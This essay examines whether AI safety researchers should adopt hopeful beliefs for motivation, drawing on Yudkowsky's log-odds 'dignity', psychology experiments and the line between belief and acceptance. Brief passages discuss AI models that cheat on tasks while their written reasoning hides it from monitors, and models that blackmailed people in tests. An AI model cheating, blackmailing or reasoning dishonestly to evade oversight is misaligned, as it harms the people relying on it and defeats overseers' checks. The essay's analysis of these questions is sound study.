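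Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of making the leap if he feels confident and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Whichever of these chances he believes he has, he will be right, because the belief affects his confidence. The evidence doesn't favour either belief until he has adopted one, so he can choose the more useful one without deceiving himself.

If confidence matters less, he can't both be accurate and get as much help as possible from confidence. Suppose his real chance is 20% plus half of whatever chance he believes he has. The only accurate belief is 40%, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. If he talks himself into believing 90%, his real chance rises to 65%. He is much safer, but he overestimates his chance by 25 points.

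This error does no harm as long as he has to jump. But if he could instead wait for a rescue party, with a 75% chance of survival, his belief that the jump gives him 90% would lead him to jump and lower his real chance of survival by ten percentage points. Confidence therefore helps most after a person has decided, and can do a lot of damage before then.

People seem to think optimism is more useful for motivation than for making decisions. Tenney and colleagues gave 80 people short stories about someone who was, for example, investing in a business or having heart surgery, and told them the person's true chance of success. Participants then said what the person should believe their chance was. On average, they recommended a belief 8.2 percentage points above the truth when the person needed motivation to work hard, but only 1.9 points above it when the person had important decisions to make,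 which was not significantly different from zero. When another 83 people estimated the true chance themselves, they recommended beliefs 12.8 and 2.6 points above their own estimates.

Tenney used an example much like James's. According to Newser's *Study* (2015), she imagined a person at a crevasse and asked whether we would want them to be optimistic or accurate about their chances of getting across. Her question suits someone who is still deciding whether to jump, but James's climber has no decision left to make. Alignment researchers are rarely in the climber's position, because they have to keep deciding whether to continue a project, which result to trust and whether a model is safe to release. A person who cultivates confidence for the work will probably bring it to those decisions too.

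Some tasks in AI safety do resemble the leap, because their outcome partly depends on what people expect. Cooperation between AI developers is one example, as Critch warned. A treaty is another, since each government is more willing to make concessions if it expects the others to sign. People who seem to believe in their work also find it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

Technical questions are different, because researchers' feelings affect whether a training method produces an honest model only through the effort and care they put in. Confidence is a drawback in an audit, since the auditors' job is to find what is wrong.

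Even where confidence helps, it can justify only a small change in a person's p(doom). Suppose a researcher's work adds 0.01 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, and hope would double her output. If she puts the chance at 5% without that extra work, her accurate estimate with it is 5.01%. James's argument can justify her believing 5.01%, but not 50%. A hopeful belief shared by thousands of people, or by the two governments negotiating a treaty, could change the odds much more. In those cases, an accurate estimate should already account for how people are likely to respond to it.

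### Changing the goal instead of the belief

Yudkowsky accepts that people struggle to stay motivated when the odds are terrible, and his answer is to give them a different goal. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three options for someone who cares about survival but thinks nothing they do has a decent chance of securing it. They can change their psychology so that bad odds don't stop them working. They can change their belief and tell themselves that something they do will make survival likely. Or they can change their goal from surviving to improving the odds. The post calls the first option ideal but very hard, and interprets Yudkowsky as recommending the third. It compares the third option to soldiers in a hopeless battle resolving to fight to their last breath, rather than persuading themselves that a miracle will save them.

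Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, makes similar distinctions using Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes. In some versions of the fable, the fox conveniently decides that the grapes are sour. In others, he loses his taste for grapes or starts to think of them as food for common animals. Only the first fox is deceiving himself about a fact. Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to the other two responses, since a person can pursue dignity without changing any probability estimates.

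Yudkowsky measures dignity in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. In base 2, the unit is a bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore adds about as much dignity as raising it from one third to one half. The first change moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, which is about one bit, and the second moves them from 1:2 to 1:1, which is exactly one bit.

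This makes small improvements to very bad odds feel worthwhile. A commenter under Ladish's post thought the main benefit was in comparing plans. If every plan seems to leave humanity with a 0% chance, a person can't rank them by probability, but may still see that one plan is worth three units of dignity and another is worth four. Another commenter, defending log-odds under the April post, said they provide an emotional reward now for steps that help only in the long run.

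Bits also add up quickly. Ten projects that each contribute one bit would raise a 1% chance of survival to 91%. Yudkowsky anticipated this, agreed that with enough bits humanity wouldn't die at all, and told readers not to get their hopes up. His warning is consistent with his estimate, because anyone who expected ten such projects to succeed should already have put the chance of survival far above 1%.

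Averaging log-odds, which made a good gamble look bad in an earlier example, can also mislead someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, a grim one in which humanity has a 1% chance of survival and a hopeful one in which it has a one-in-three chance. One action helps only if the grim hypothesis is true, and another helps only if the hopeful one is.

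| Action | Effect if its picture is true | Average gain in log-odds | Average gain in survival chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps in the grim case | 1% to 2% | 0.51 bits | 0.5 points |
| Helps in the hopeful case | One third to one half | 0.50 bits | 8.3 points |

Someone who averages the log-odds will slightly prefer the first action, although the second adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival. She would even have a reason to avoid learning which picture is true, as a commenter under the April post noticed. She puts the overall chance of survival at about 17%, or −2.3 bits. If she learned the truth, her estimate would become −6.6 bits or −1 bit with equal probability, which averages −3.8. Learning the truth would therefore lower her average log-odds by 1.5 bits, even though it does humanity no harm and would tell her which action to choose.

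She can avoid both mistakes by calculating the unconditional estimate before converting it to log-odds. The first action raises her overall estimate from 17.2% to 17.7%, a gain of 0.05 bits. The second raises it from 17.2% to 25.5%, a gain of 0.72 bits. Log-odds always rise when the probability rises, so this method ranks actions in the same order as percentage points do. Dignity is therefore a safe goal for people who include all the possibilities in their estimate before taking the logarithm.

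### Turner's objection to dignity

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought dignity was the wrong goal even if Yudkowsky was right about the odds. He imagined his mother starving inside a professionally secured vault when he had no experience as a burglar. He could look for dignified plans, which would work if somebody had installed the door badly, or he could look for a way to get her out. Turner argued that looking for a way to get her out would make him more likely to find good plans, including the dignified ones, and that he could do this while remembering that he would probably fail.

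Turner supported this with an older essay by Yudkowsky, *Trying to Try*. In its example, a person who wants only to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and feel satisfied, while a person who wants the money will keep looking for something better. Turner feared that people who want only to improve the odds will likewise settle for too little.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* cites the same essay and concedes the resemblance, but still considers a changed goal less harmful than a changed belief. That ranking seems right, because someone who settles for a feeble but dignified plan still has accurate probabilities, and she or a colleague can use them to compare it with a better plan. If she instead talks herself into a 50% chance of survival, she damages the information she would need to find her mistake.

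But Turner's proposal changes neither the goal nor the belief, so this defence doesn't count against it. His proposal is effectively the option that the post called ideal but hard. Turner and Ladish both say they can aim to win while expecting to lose, and people who can do this don't need to aim for dignity instead. Turner said only that aiming for dignity was unwise for people like him.

Bovens warns that people who are too good at coping may lose the courage to change their situation, which supports Turner's view. His example is an underpaid worker who develops simple tastes instead of asking for a raise. A researcher who has made peace with a respectable defeat could overlook a real chance of success in the same way. Bovens thinks coping is best when the situation can't be changed, and people working on AI safety don't know whether theirs can.

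A commenter under the April post defended smaller goals with the example of a person who sets out early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As evidence against the project builds up, the person can't bear to give up, so they make plans that assume time travel is possible. If they were willing to settle for a flying car, they could plan for the world as it is. Choosing a smaller goal is good advice for somebody whose first goal is impossible, but it may mean giving up too soon if that goal is merely unlikely.

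### Experiments on optimism

The motivational argument also works only if a hopeful estimate improves people's work. Tenney and colleagues tested this by giving people false feedback about their ability. In one experiment, 102 people recruited online took a practice test in guessing strangers' ages from photographs. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that they would probably get 70% right on the real test and told the rest 30%. The first group then expected to get 66% right and the second 44%, but they scored 42.7% and 39.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Other people, who were paid for accurate forecasts, predicted that the two groups would score 61% and 47%.

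A maths test with 203 people gave an even smaller difference, 45.3% against 44.0%. An in-person repeat with Berkeley students gave scores of 54.4% and 54.0%. In a further version, the group with low expectations did best, probably because it happened to include people who were better at maths.

These tests left little room for extra effort, so Tenney and colleagues also used puzzles from *Where's Waldo?*, in which people search a crowded picture for one character and can give up whenever they like. They told 310 participants that they had either high or low skill at finding him. The optimistic group searched for an average of 15.0 minutes and the pessimistic group for 12.4. The optimistic group solved 5.6 of the 12 puzzles on average and the pessimistic group 5.3, again not a significant difference. Forecasters had expected them to solve 8.1 and 6.1.

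So optimism made people keep going about 20% longer but didn't clearly make them more successful. Given the spread of the scores, though, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 0.85 puzzles, or 16%. Tenney and colleagues thought optimism might help more on tasks where effort matters most. They also thought people overrate it because confident people often do succeed, since many of them have good reason to be confident.

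For alignment researchers, the effect on persistence is probably the most relevant result. Someone who persists 20% longer over a ten-year career does two more years of work, which could be worth far more than a few extra minutes on a puzzle. But a Waldo puzzle always has an answer, while a researcher may spend those two years on an approach that doesn't work. The experiment couldn't test whether the optimists would know when to stop.

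The feedback also concerned people's own skill at a task they were about to do, so these experiments don't show that believing in a better future for humanity makes anyone work longer. They are better evidence about the discouraged researcher whom Ladish met than about a general fear of doom. Researchers who keep hearing that their plans will fail may well give up sooner, as the pessimistic Waldo players did.

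### Imagining success

The most upvoted reply and Ladish's post both recommend dwelling on a wonderful future, and psychologists have tested something close to this. In Oettingen and Mayer's studies, people who expected success did better, but those with more positive daydreams about it put in less effort and did worse. A person can expect success without having positive daydreams about it, or enjoy daydreaming about a job they don't expect to get.

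Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, randomly assigned students to different kinds of fantasy to test whether the daydreams were a cause. They argued that people who savor an imagined success relax as if it had already happened. In their first experiment, 164 women imagined something trivial, wearing glamorous high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined that everything about the shoes was wonderful, while the others questioned whether it would be. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for effort, differed only slightly between the groups, falling by 1.7 points in the first and rising by 0.2 in the second.

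The next two experiments are closer to work. In one, 50 students imagined either that they had won a $200 essay prize and everything about it went well, or that winning was uncertain and things went badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated their energy at 2.2 and the second at 2.8. In the other, students either imagined an ideal week ahead or wrote down their thoughts about the week. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic right away and reported a week later that they had accomplished less. Only 40 of the 49 students came back for the second session, more of the dropouts had imagined an ideal week, and the result was barely significant.

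A fourth experiment suggested that fantasies are most relaxing when they are about meeting an urgent need. Among students who had drunk as much water as they wanted, blood pressure fell by 7.1 points after they imagined getting an excellent exam grade, but by only 1.6 after they imagined a cold drink. Thirsty students tended to show the opposite pattern. If the effect is real, a person who badly wants humanity to survive might be especially likely to relax after picturing a future in which it has.

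The evidence is still thin because the samples were small, and blood pressure and self-reported energy are indirect measures of how much work someone will do. *From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019), a review, also concludes that positive fantasies make people feel accomplished but lead to less effort and success. However, Oettingen co-wrote both papers. Kappes and Oettingen also note that such fantasies may help with very easy tasks and can reduce anxiety. A frightened researcher who can't sleep might benefit from such a fantasy in the evening, even if it would be a poor way to start the working day.

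Ladish may avoid the problem because he doesn't imagine an easy path to his glorious future. The harmful fantasies in these experiments mostly left out obstacles, while he says he looks at the grim probabilities too. Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005) found, in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, that when people set a fantasy against the realities standing in its way, their commitment became closely linked to how likely they thought success was.

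Comparing a wish with its obstacles should strengthen a person's commitment if success looks likely and weaken it if success looks unlikely. A researcher who compared the wish "humanity survives" with a 95% p(doom) might sensibly decide to do something else. If she compared "this method catches deceptive models in our tests" with the obstacles to that, she could find the goal within reach and become more committed. The exercise therefore works better for people with bleak estimates when they apply it to their next project instead of humanity's survival.

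### Working well while expecting the worst

Defensive pessimists, as psychologists call them, typically prepare for a challenge by setting low expectations and thinking through what could go wrong. Kappes and Oettingen describe a 1992 experiment by Showers in which defensive pessimists had to get to know someone in conversation. Those who first imagined the conversation going well put in less effort and did worse than those who imagined it going badly. The effect did not appear in people who were not defensive pessimists.

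In a 1996 experiment by Spencer and Norem, people threw darts after imagining either a perfect performance or missing the target and correcting their mistakes. Those who imagined correcting mistakes scored higher, whether or not they were defensive pessimists. In an older experiment, people who explained an imagined failure solved more word puzzles than people who explained an imagined success, provided that nobody had asked them to state their expectations.

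These results count against the second step of the argument, since people who pictured failure often worked better than those who pictured success. But the failures they pictured were small and correctable. A dart player who imagines missing to the left can aim further to the right. The closest equivalent in research is to imagine how an experiment might mislead the researchers and add a test to prevent that. Picturing human extinction doesn't show a researcher what to correct, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would improve anyone's work.

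Research on climate change is closer in scale to AI risk, because it concerns a global danger that no individual can prevent. Hornsey and Fielding reported in 2016 that a message about progress in reducing carbon emissions left readers less distressed than a gloomier message, and that people who felt less distressed were less motivated to help. Good news can apparently reduce effort by making a problem seem less urgent.

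Bad news can also discourage effort. A 2024 study by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. A message that stressed the frightening effects of climate change increased online sharing of information the most, by about 12 percentage points. But it reduced the amount of work people did on a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and none of the other methods increased that work.

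Alignment research is more like the tedious task than like sharing a post, so the second result is a reason to doubt that fear will keep researchers going. But both studies measured how members of the public reacted to a single message. People who work in AI safety have already heard the bad news many times, and most of those who couldn't work because of it have left the field. Another bleak essay probably affects those who remain less than it affects a student deciding whether to join.

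## Acting on an assumption without believing it

Ladish's card player plans around a card she probably won't draw, and Pettit's hopeful person acts as if success were likely without thinking that it is. Both must act on an assumption without believing it. People do this all the time in ordinary jobs, but it is less clear that they can do it for years on a subject as frightening as human extinction.

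### Belief and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as involuntary and acceptance as a choice. A person can't decide to believe that it will rain this afternoon but can decide to plan as if it will. Belief also comes in degrees, while acceptance is all or nothing, because a person either uses a premise or doesn't. Someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to whatever they think follows from them.

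Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should state what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror who has read about the case in a newspaper may feel sure that the defendant is guilty, yet vote to acquit because the evidence in court didn't prove it. She still believes he is guilty, but she has followed a rule about which premises a juror may use.

Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, stressed that a person can reasonably accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. For example, a defence lawyer assumes her client is innocent when she plans her questions for a witness. If the prosecutor offers a deal, she has to drop that assumption and tell the client how likely a conviction is. Her beliefs about the client should be the same in both situations, since the evidence is the same.

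A builder does something similar with costs. She expects the materials for a house extension to cost about £48,000, but thinks they could cost as much as £60,000. Running out of money halfway would leave her customer without a roof, so she budgets for £60,000. She would still turn down an even bet that the cost will exceed £55,000. She isn't pretending, because she sets the money aside. She also can't renegotiate the budget every time the price of timber changes. Bratman argued that people need settled premises like hers because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

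Acting on a favourable assumption is riskier than acting on a pessimistic one, because a researcher loses little if a pessimistic assumption turns out to be false. For example, a researcher might want to know whether an AI model cheats when it gets the chance. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and she assumes that this text accurately describes how it reaches its answers. This assumption lets her test the model by giving it tasks with a tempting shortcut and reading its reasoning for any plan to take it.

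Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the reasoning is honest and, independently, a 20% chance that the model cheats. For simplicity, suppose also that the test always detects cheating when the reasoning is honest and never when it isn't. If the model passes, she can conclude that it doesn't cheat, assuming its reasoning is honest. Without that assumption, her estimate of the chance that it cheats should fall from 20% to about 7% (0.06 ÷ 0.86). If her company then asks whether the model is safe to release, she should report the 7% estimate.

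### Plans that feel like predictions

Yudkowsky wants people to keep questions of fact completely separate from the question of what would be useful to believe, a separation he calls a firewall. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), he answers people who ask how he copes with the approaching end of the world, and describes how he maintains the firewall. One of his methods is simply to decide to stay sane. He warns against summarising this as a decision not to expect to go insane, because whether he will go insane is a question of fact that he can't settle by choosing an answer. Instead, he decides to leave any breakdown out of his plans.

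To get out of bed, for example, he turns his attention to the part of his mind that holds his next action, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it take effect a few seconds later. The image feels like a prediction, but he doesn't try to convince himself that he is more likely to get up than past mornings suggest. In his view, the brain reuses some of its machinery for prediction to control the body, so a plan can feel like an expectation. He counts the image as a plan because its function is to get him out of bed.

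Yudkowsky considers this a quirk of human biology, and points out that the chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning apart and played very well. People can also harm themselves through the quirk. He thinks that if they keep repeating that going mad would be the natural response to bad news, the idea may become part of the script they act out.

He expected almost nobody to be able to copy his methods, and the comments give mixed support for that. One reader recognised the trick as visualisation and said it requires being honest about whether you intend to do the thing. Another tried it and couldn't do it as described, but found getting out of bed easier anyway. So the trick may help some people for reasons largely unrelated to his explanation.

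### Beliefs that make themselves true

A hyperstition is a belief that becomes true if people believe it. LessWrong quotes Scott Alexander's example of a bank run, in which a rumour that the bank is collapsing makes everyone withdraw their money, which causes the collapse. Some people recommend adopting such beliefs on purpose, which Yudkowsky regards as lying to yourself under a more marketable name. He grants that it can work. Someone who expects the method to get them out of bed may change their plan along with their prediction, and then get up. He objects that they could have changed the plan without changing the prediction.

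That answer works for getting out of bed, where only one person's plan matters, but it is less complete when the outcome depends on what several people expect of one another. A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that planning and prediction are easy to separate only for someone with a few options to compare, and that otherwise they become entangled. For example, a writer deciding which readers a blog post is for needs to predict whether the post will contain a certain idea, but that is also her decision, and it depends partly on which readers she chooses. Another example in the same discussion was coordination, where people seem to make a leap of faith and act as though everyone already knew that everyone else would join in.

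Suppose two AI companies are each considering a pause. A company gains 2 units if both pause, loses 3 if it pauses alone, and gains or loses nothing if it carries on. Pausing is therefore worthwhile for a company that thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pause. If both expect the other to pause, both do, and if neither expects it, neither does, so either forecast proves correct when both companies share it. As with James's climber, the evidence doesn't favour either forecast until people have adopted one.

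The firewall doesn't determine which forecast the companies should adopt, but they don't have to convince themselves to trust each other. They could agree to inspections that let each one resume work as soon as it caught the other cheating. If that reduced the loss from pausing alone from 3 units to 0.5, pausing would be worthwhile for each company at any chance above 20% that the other would pause too. Both could then accept "we will both pause" as a premise for the first month while privately doubting it.

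The same idea appears in arguments about what people should say in public. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the view that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could be both if it is false now but would become true if enough people gave up. But being self-fulfilling is only a reason not to spread the belief, and whether it is false is a separate question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Calling a forecast self-fulfilling carries this danger because it can discourage people from stating a view that nobody has refuted.

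In discussions of AI, "hyperstition" also refers more narrowly to the idea that stories and essays about dangerous AI end up in training data and make models dangerous. Anthropic has said it believes its models' blackmail in tests originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the research Anthropic linked to was mostly about something else. In that research, training a model to reason through ethical dilemmas reduced the bad behaviour more than training it on stories about admirable AIs. A commenter replied that the stories also helped, and that more of them helped more, which is some evidence that the fiction a model learns from affects its behaviour.

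Even if Anthropic is right, a model trained on a frightening essay would learn the same thing from it whether or not the author believed it. A company worried about such essays can therefore remove them from its training data without anyone having to become more optimistic.

### The case for real confidence

Some people think a very hard project requires both a well-chosen plan and a person who expects to succeed. They mean an expectation at the level where the mind plans its actions, whatever probability the person would give if asked. Someone who is sure that ghosts don't exist may still sleep badly in a supposedly haunted house. Similarly, a founder may calculate that a company is worth starting and still work like someone who expects it to fail.

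A founder with a 10% chance of making $10 million, who would otherwise earn $500,000 in salary, can believe the odds completely and still come out ahead on average. So people who hold this view overstate it when they say that nobody would start a company if they really believed the odds applied to them. The haunted house is a better argument, but it also shows that a feeling can differ from a considered estimate, so someone could feel confident and still have an accurate estimate. Yudkowsky would call the confident part a plan. When the evidence gets worse, a person who regards their confidence as a plan has a reason to keep checking whether the plan is still a good one.

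Anna Salamon took a position between these in *Believing In* (2024). She compared ordinary beliefs to bets on things the bettor can't affect, and "believing in" a project to backing it on a crowdfunding site. Someone who says she believes in her bakery mainly means she is putting money and effort into it and expects the effort to be worthwhile, though she needn't be surprised if the bakery fails.

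Salamon gives the example of a difficult email that will probably take her ten hours to write, including interruptions and second thoughts. She may still work as if it will take three hours and nothing will go wrong. She can use that assumption to decide how long to spend looking for a single word, which she can't do with the ten-hour forecast. If a colleague asks when the email will arrive, she should base her answer on the forecast.

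A reviewer of *Believing In* had a friend who carries out large projects. The reviewer thought these projects were more achievable than the friend's colleagues realised, "because he has delusion on his side". That may be true of the friend, but people are less likely to remember those who were equally deluded and whose projects failed.

In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a January 2014 post, Nate Soares defended deliberately holding some false beliefs. He described keeping them in mental compartments, which he entered when he needed to be especially productive. In one compartment, he was 100% certain that he could understand any idea a human had ever had, though outside it he thought this moderately likely. In another, he believed his willpower never ran out, although he knew that it did. He called these "local" beliefs and warned readers to keep checking them against their real beliefs, so that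 the false ones didn't spread outside their compartments.

Soares treated his beliefs about AI differently. He had convinced his intuitions that unfriendly AI would arrive in 15 years, while his considered view was that it would take decades and might not be the main danger. He held this intuitive belief all the time, not just in certain contexts. He did this to help himself specialise. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on it full-time than for everyone to give it 30% of their time. But he found it hard to devote himself to something that felt like only 30% of what mattered, so he made it feel like an emergency. He did not recommend this to others, and warned that it could cause guilt and intense stress.

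The 15 years end in January 2029, which is no longer far-fetched. Christiano's three-year estimate of takeover risk runs until later that year. But Soares can't take much credit if the number turns out to be close, because he chose it for its effect on his work, against his own reading of the evidence. It would have given him the same urgency if AI had stalled.

Soares has since disowned the post. A note above it now says that people can get all the same benefits without compromising their beliefs.

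### How a premise turns into a belief

*Don't Believe Wrong Things* recommends using frameworks one knows to be false, but warns that people can convince themselves of something wrong. The researcher who assumed her model's reasoning was honest could come to believe it without ever deciding to.

At first she writes "assuming honest reasoning (70%)" in her notes. But acceptance is all or nothing, so the 70% doesn't affect the test, and she soon stops writing it down. She repeats the premise in meetings, and people tend to find a statement more credible the more often they hear it. In her report, she writes that the model doesn't cheat. A new colleague reads the report, builds a monitoring system on it, and never learns that the report depended on an assumption. Salamon noted that teams often coordinate through shared "as if" beliefs that no member holds individually. This is useful as long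 as somebody remembers which beliefs are only assumed.

Building on a premise also changes which questions people ask. Bratman described plans as a filter, because people mostly consider options consistent with what they have already decided. Once the monitoring system depends on honest reasoning, a proposal to study models without reading their reasoning looks like a distraction, even though that work could reveal whether the premise is false.

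Passing results don't support the researcher's assumption that the models' reasoning is honest, though they will probably make her feel surer of her method. Suppose she tests ten different models and all of them pass. If the reasoning is honest and each model has a 20% chance of cheating, she should have caught about two. Ten passes in a row would happen only 11% of the time with honest reasoning, and every time with dishonest reasoning. If she is sure of the 20%, and the reasoning is honest either in all ten models or in none, her estimate that it is honest should fall from 70% to 20%. If she is unsure how common cheating is, her estimate should fall by less, because the passes may simply mean that cheating is rare.

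Defending the premise in public adds another pressure to believe it. When a funder asks whether the test works, it is awkward to answer "probably, if the reasoning is honest." Being on a side can affect what people expect even when they didn't choose it. Windschitl and colleagues assigned students to sides in toy-car races, and the students then tended to predict that their side would win. A researcher who has argued for her method at conferences is much more attached to it than those students were to their sides.

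Salamon suggests that people who have to inspire others ask whether their words would still persuade listeners who could see the reasoning that produced them. A chief executive who says "I'm putting two years into this, and here is how it could work" would pass this test, but one who quotes better odds than she believes because investors like them would fail it.

### Whether people can keep the two apart

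Most of the direct evidence is self-report. Salamon says she learned to separate her targets from her forecasts, partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours. She practised playing to win while knowing she would probably lose, until her effort no longer depended on her forecast. She thinks this was hard at first because missing a target hurt her pride. She cites two other people who describe learning something similar. These reports suggest that practice can help, at least in games, where players soon find out whether they have won.

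Other people found that pretending could change their real attitudes. A commenter under *Dark Arts of Rationality* decided to pretend not to mind that some women tell white lies when they turn men down, because the attitude seemed useful. The commenter had only meant to pretend, but over time really did stop minding. The commenter saw no harm in the change, and may well have been right.

The most detailed account is *A Dialogue on Doublethink*, which a writer named Brienne posted in May 2014, partly in answer to Soares. Brienne stopped habitually running late by learning to believe in earlier deadlines and forget the real ones. For example, Brienne would believe that a 2:30 flight left at 2:00, and be surprised at the airport to have an extra half hour. The trick worked so smoothly that Brienne took about three months to notice it. After that, Brienne needed a reminder before important appointments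 that there were still ten minutes to go, to avoid giving up on the other person and leaving.

Brienne later gave up all deliberate false beliefs and discovered an unintended one. A boyfriend had been saying for months that Brienne seemed to resent his requests. Brienne had sincerely denied it, but he was right. Brienne blamed a habit formed by protecting deliberate false beliefs, which requires ignoring the small feeling that something doesn't add up. The feeling passes in a fraction of a second, too fast to decide each time whether to ignore it, so ignoring it becomes automatic. After giving up deliberate false beliefs, Brienne went from acting on such feelings a couple of times a week to several times a day.

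The explanation is plausible, but the story is weak evidence for it. Plenty of people who have never practised doublethink fail to notice that they resent their partners, and anyone who has just resolved to look for hidden conflicts will find more of them. Soares was not persuaded, and replied that he had met many people who reasoned better than he did but got less done because they lacked motivation rather than accuracy.

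Brienne's account shows how deliberate false belief differs from acceptance. The builder could have planned to be at the gate for 2:00 while remembering that the flight left at 2:30, so she wouldn't have needed reminders to protect her from her own trick. Brienne gave up the trick and is now sometimes late, so remembering the real time has a drawback for some people.

Self-reports are also unreliable here, because someone whose premise has turned into a belief will sincerely say that the evidence supports it. A better study would randomly assign researchers to plan on a doubtful premise for several months, then compare how likely they think it is with the estimates of colleagues who saw the same evidence but planned on something else. It should ask for predictions as well as probabilities, since the experiments on wishful thinking found that people's wishes affected their predictions more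 than their probabilities. If the same is true of premises, a researcher could give a sensible probability when asked and still commit her next three years of work to the premise.

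## How pessimism can also be a convenient assumption

Underestimating the odds of success can be as convenient as overestimating them. Nobody can know that "we are doomed unless A" without ruling out every way that humanity might survive if A is false, so the claim is less cautious than it sounds. Arnold's players made the same kind of claim about their puzzle levels, and they were wrong each time.

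Overstating how poor humanity's chances are makes reckless plans look better. Suppose a group is considering a drastic scheme that has a 5% chance of saving humanity but would ruin all other efforts if it failed. If the group believes humanity otherwise has a 1% chance of survival, it will expect the scheme to improve the odds fivefold. But if the true chance is 20%, the scheme will cut it to 5%.

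Excessive pessimism also makes giving up look better. Under Shlegeris's rule, the value of alignment work is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. Someone who believes p is 1% when it is really 20% will therefore value their ordinary work at about a sixteenth of its real worth. They may respond by gambling if they are bold or quitting if they are tired, and either way they will feel they had no choice given the facts.

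### Why gloom can be attractive

Ruby Bloom, a LessWrong writer who expects doom, describes the temptation firsthand in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). Bloom compares facing doom to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone is ill, including Bloom's baby daughter. Bloom rejects every comforting falsehood and thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe whatever is pleasant and convenient.

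Bloom also admits to being drawn to the most pessimistic view. Uncertainty is hard to live with, and raising one's p(doom) can bring relief by making the future feel more certain. Bad news also hurts less when a person has already given up hope, and depression seems to make all of a person's predictions more negative. Bloom tries to resist these pressures and stay calibrated, and so leaves perhaps a 3% or 5% chance that humanity gets lucky.

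Bloom deserves credit for that candour, but people can notice a bias without knowing how far it has moved their estimate. A commenter on the essay put the probability of doom at 90–95% and added that odds of 9:1 feel emotionally like "that's what's happening". Someone who plans based on that feeling will ignore the remaining 5–10%, which includes every outcome in which humanity survives.

Experiments support parts of Bloom's account. In a 2016 study by de Berker and colleagues, 45 volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock, and got a painful electric shock whenever there was. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50%, and less stressed when they knew it was coming. But the study didn't test whether people exaggerate a danger to escape doubt. Bloom also mentions research on ambiguity aversion, but it mostly shows that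 people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which is different from preferring certain disaster.

People do lower their expectations to prepare for bad news. Shepperd and colleagues reported in 1996 that students became more pessimistic about their exam marks as the time to receive them approached. This could explain sudden pessimism before an important announcement. It explains a p(doom) that stays high for years less well, because nobody knows when the result will arrive and the pessimist has to feel bad in the meantime.

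There is also evidence that low mood makes people's forecasts more pessimistic. Johnson and Tversky found in 1983 that people who had just read about someone's death gave higher estimates of how often people die from many causes, including causes unrelated to the story. Someone who reads about rogue AI agents every morning may become more pessimistic about treaties too, although the agents' behaviour is only weak evidence about diplomacy.

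Some people would answer that sad people see the world more accurately, an idea known as depressive realism, but later research has found little support for it. The idea comes from a 1979 study by Alloy and Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. Depressed students judged fairly accurately, while the others sometimes thought they had control when they had none. In 2012, Moore and Fresco combined 75 studies and found only a tiny effect. In 2022, Dev and colleagues repeated the button task with better measures, testing 246 people recruited online and 134 students. They found no link in either group between symptoms of depression and overconfidence or illusions of control.

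Sadness is therefore no reason to trust a person's forecast more. If they can give good reasons for the forecast, sadness is no reason to discount it either, because, as Bloom points out, expecting doom can also cause depression. The laboratory evidence for wishful thinking is stronger than the evidence for convenient pessimism, but individuals can infer little from average results about whether they themselves err toward optimism or pessimism.

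One commenter under Bloom's essay suggested an exercise that might help a person find out, which is to spend a few minutes privately making the best possible case that p(doom) is close to zero. The commenter meant it as therapy for people who can't stop thinking about doom, but it is also a quick way to check an estimate. A pessimist who finds the exercise unbearable, or who can't think of a single argument, has probably not considered the other side properly.

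### How accurate the pessimists have been

People who share a bleak outlook can still disagree widely about the odds. In May 2021, Bensinger asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. He published the 44 replies, which had a median of 30%, in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Only five of the 17 people he asked at MIRI replied, with answers of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

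Someone who answers 66% gives humanity a 34% chance of avoiding that loss, which is 17 times the 2% chance given by someone who answers 98%. By the p × (1 − p) rule, they should also expect about 11 times as much from the same alignment work. So even at the institute best known for its pessimism, some people had much stronger reasons to continue than others. The answers aren't estimates of the chance of extinction, though. As one respondent pointed out, "drastically less" could also describe a wonderful future that might have been even better.

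Bensinger also reported that he had misjudged his own field. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of such a loss from unsolved technical problems. When he asked a very similar question in the survey, 58% of respondents from those organisations gave a chance that high. He thought views had probably shifted since 2017, but also that he should have hedged more.

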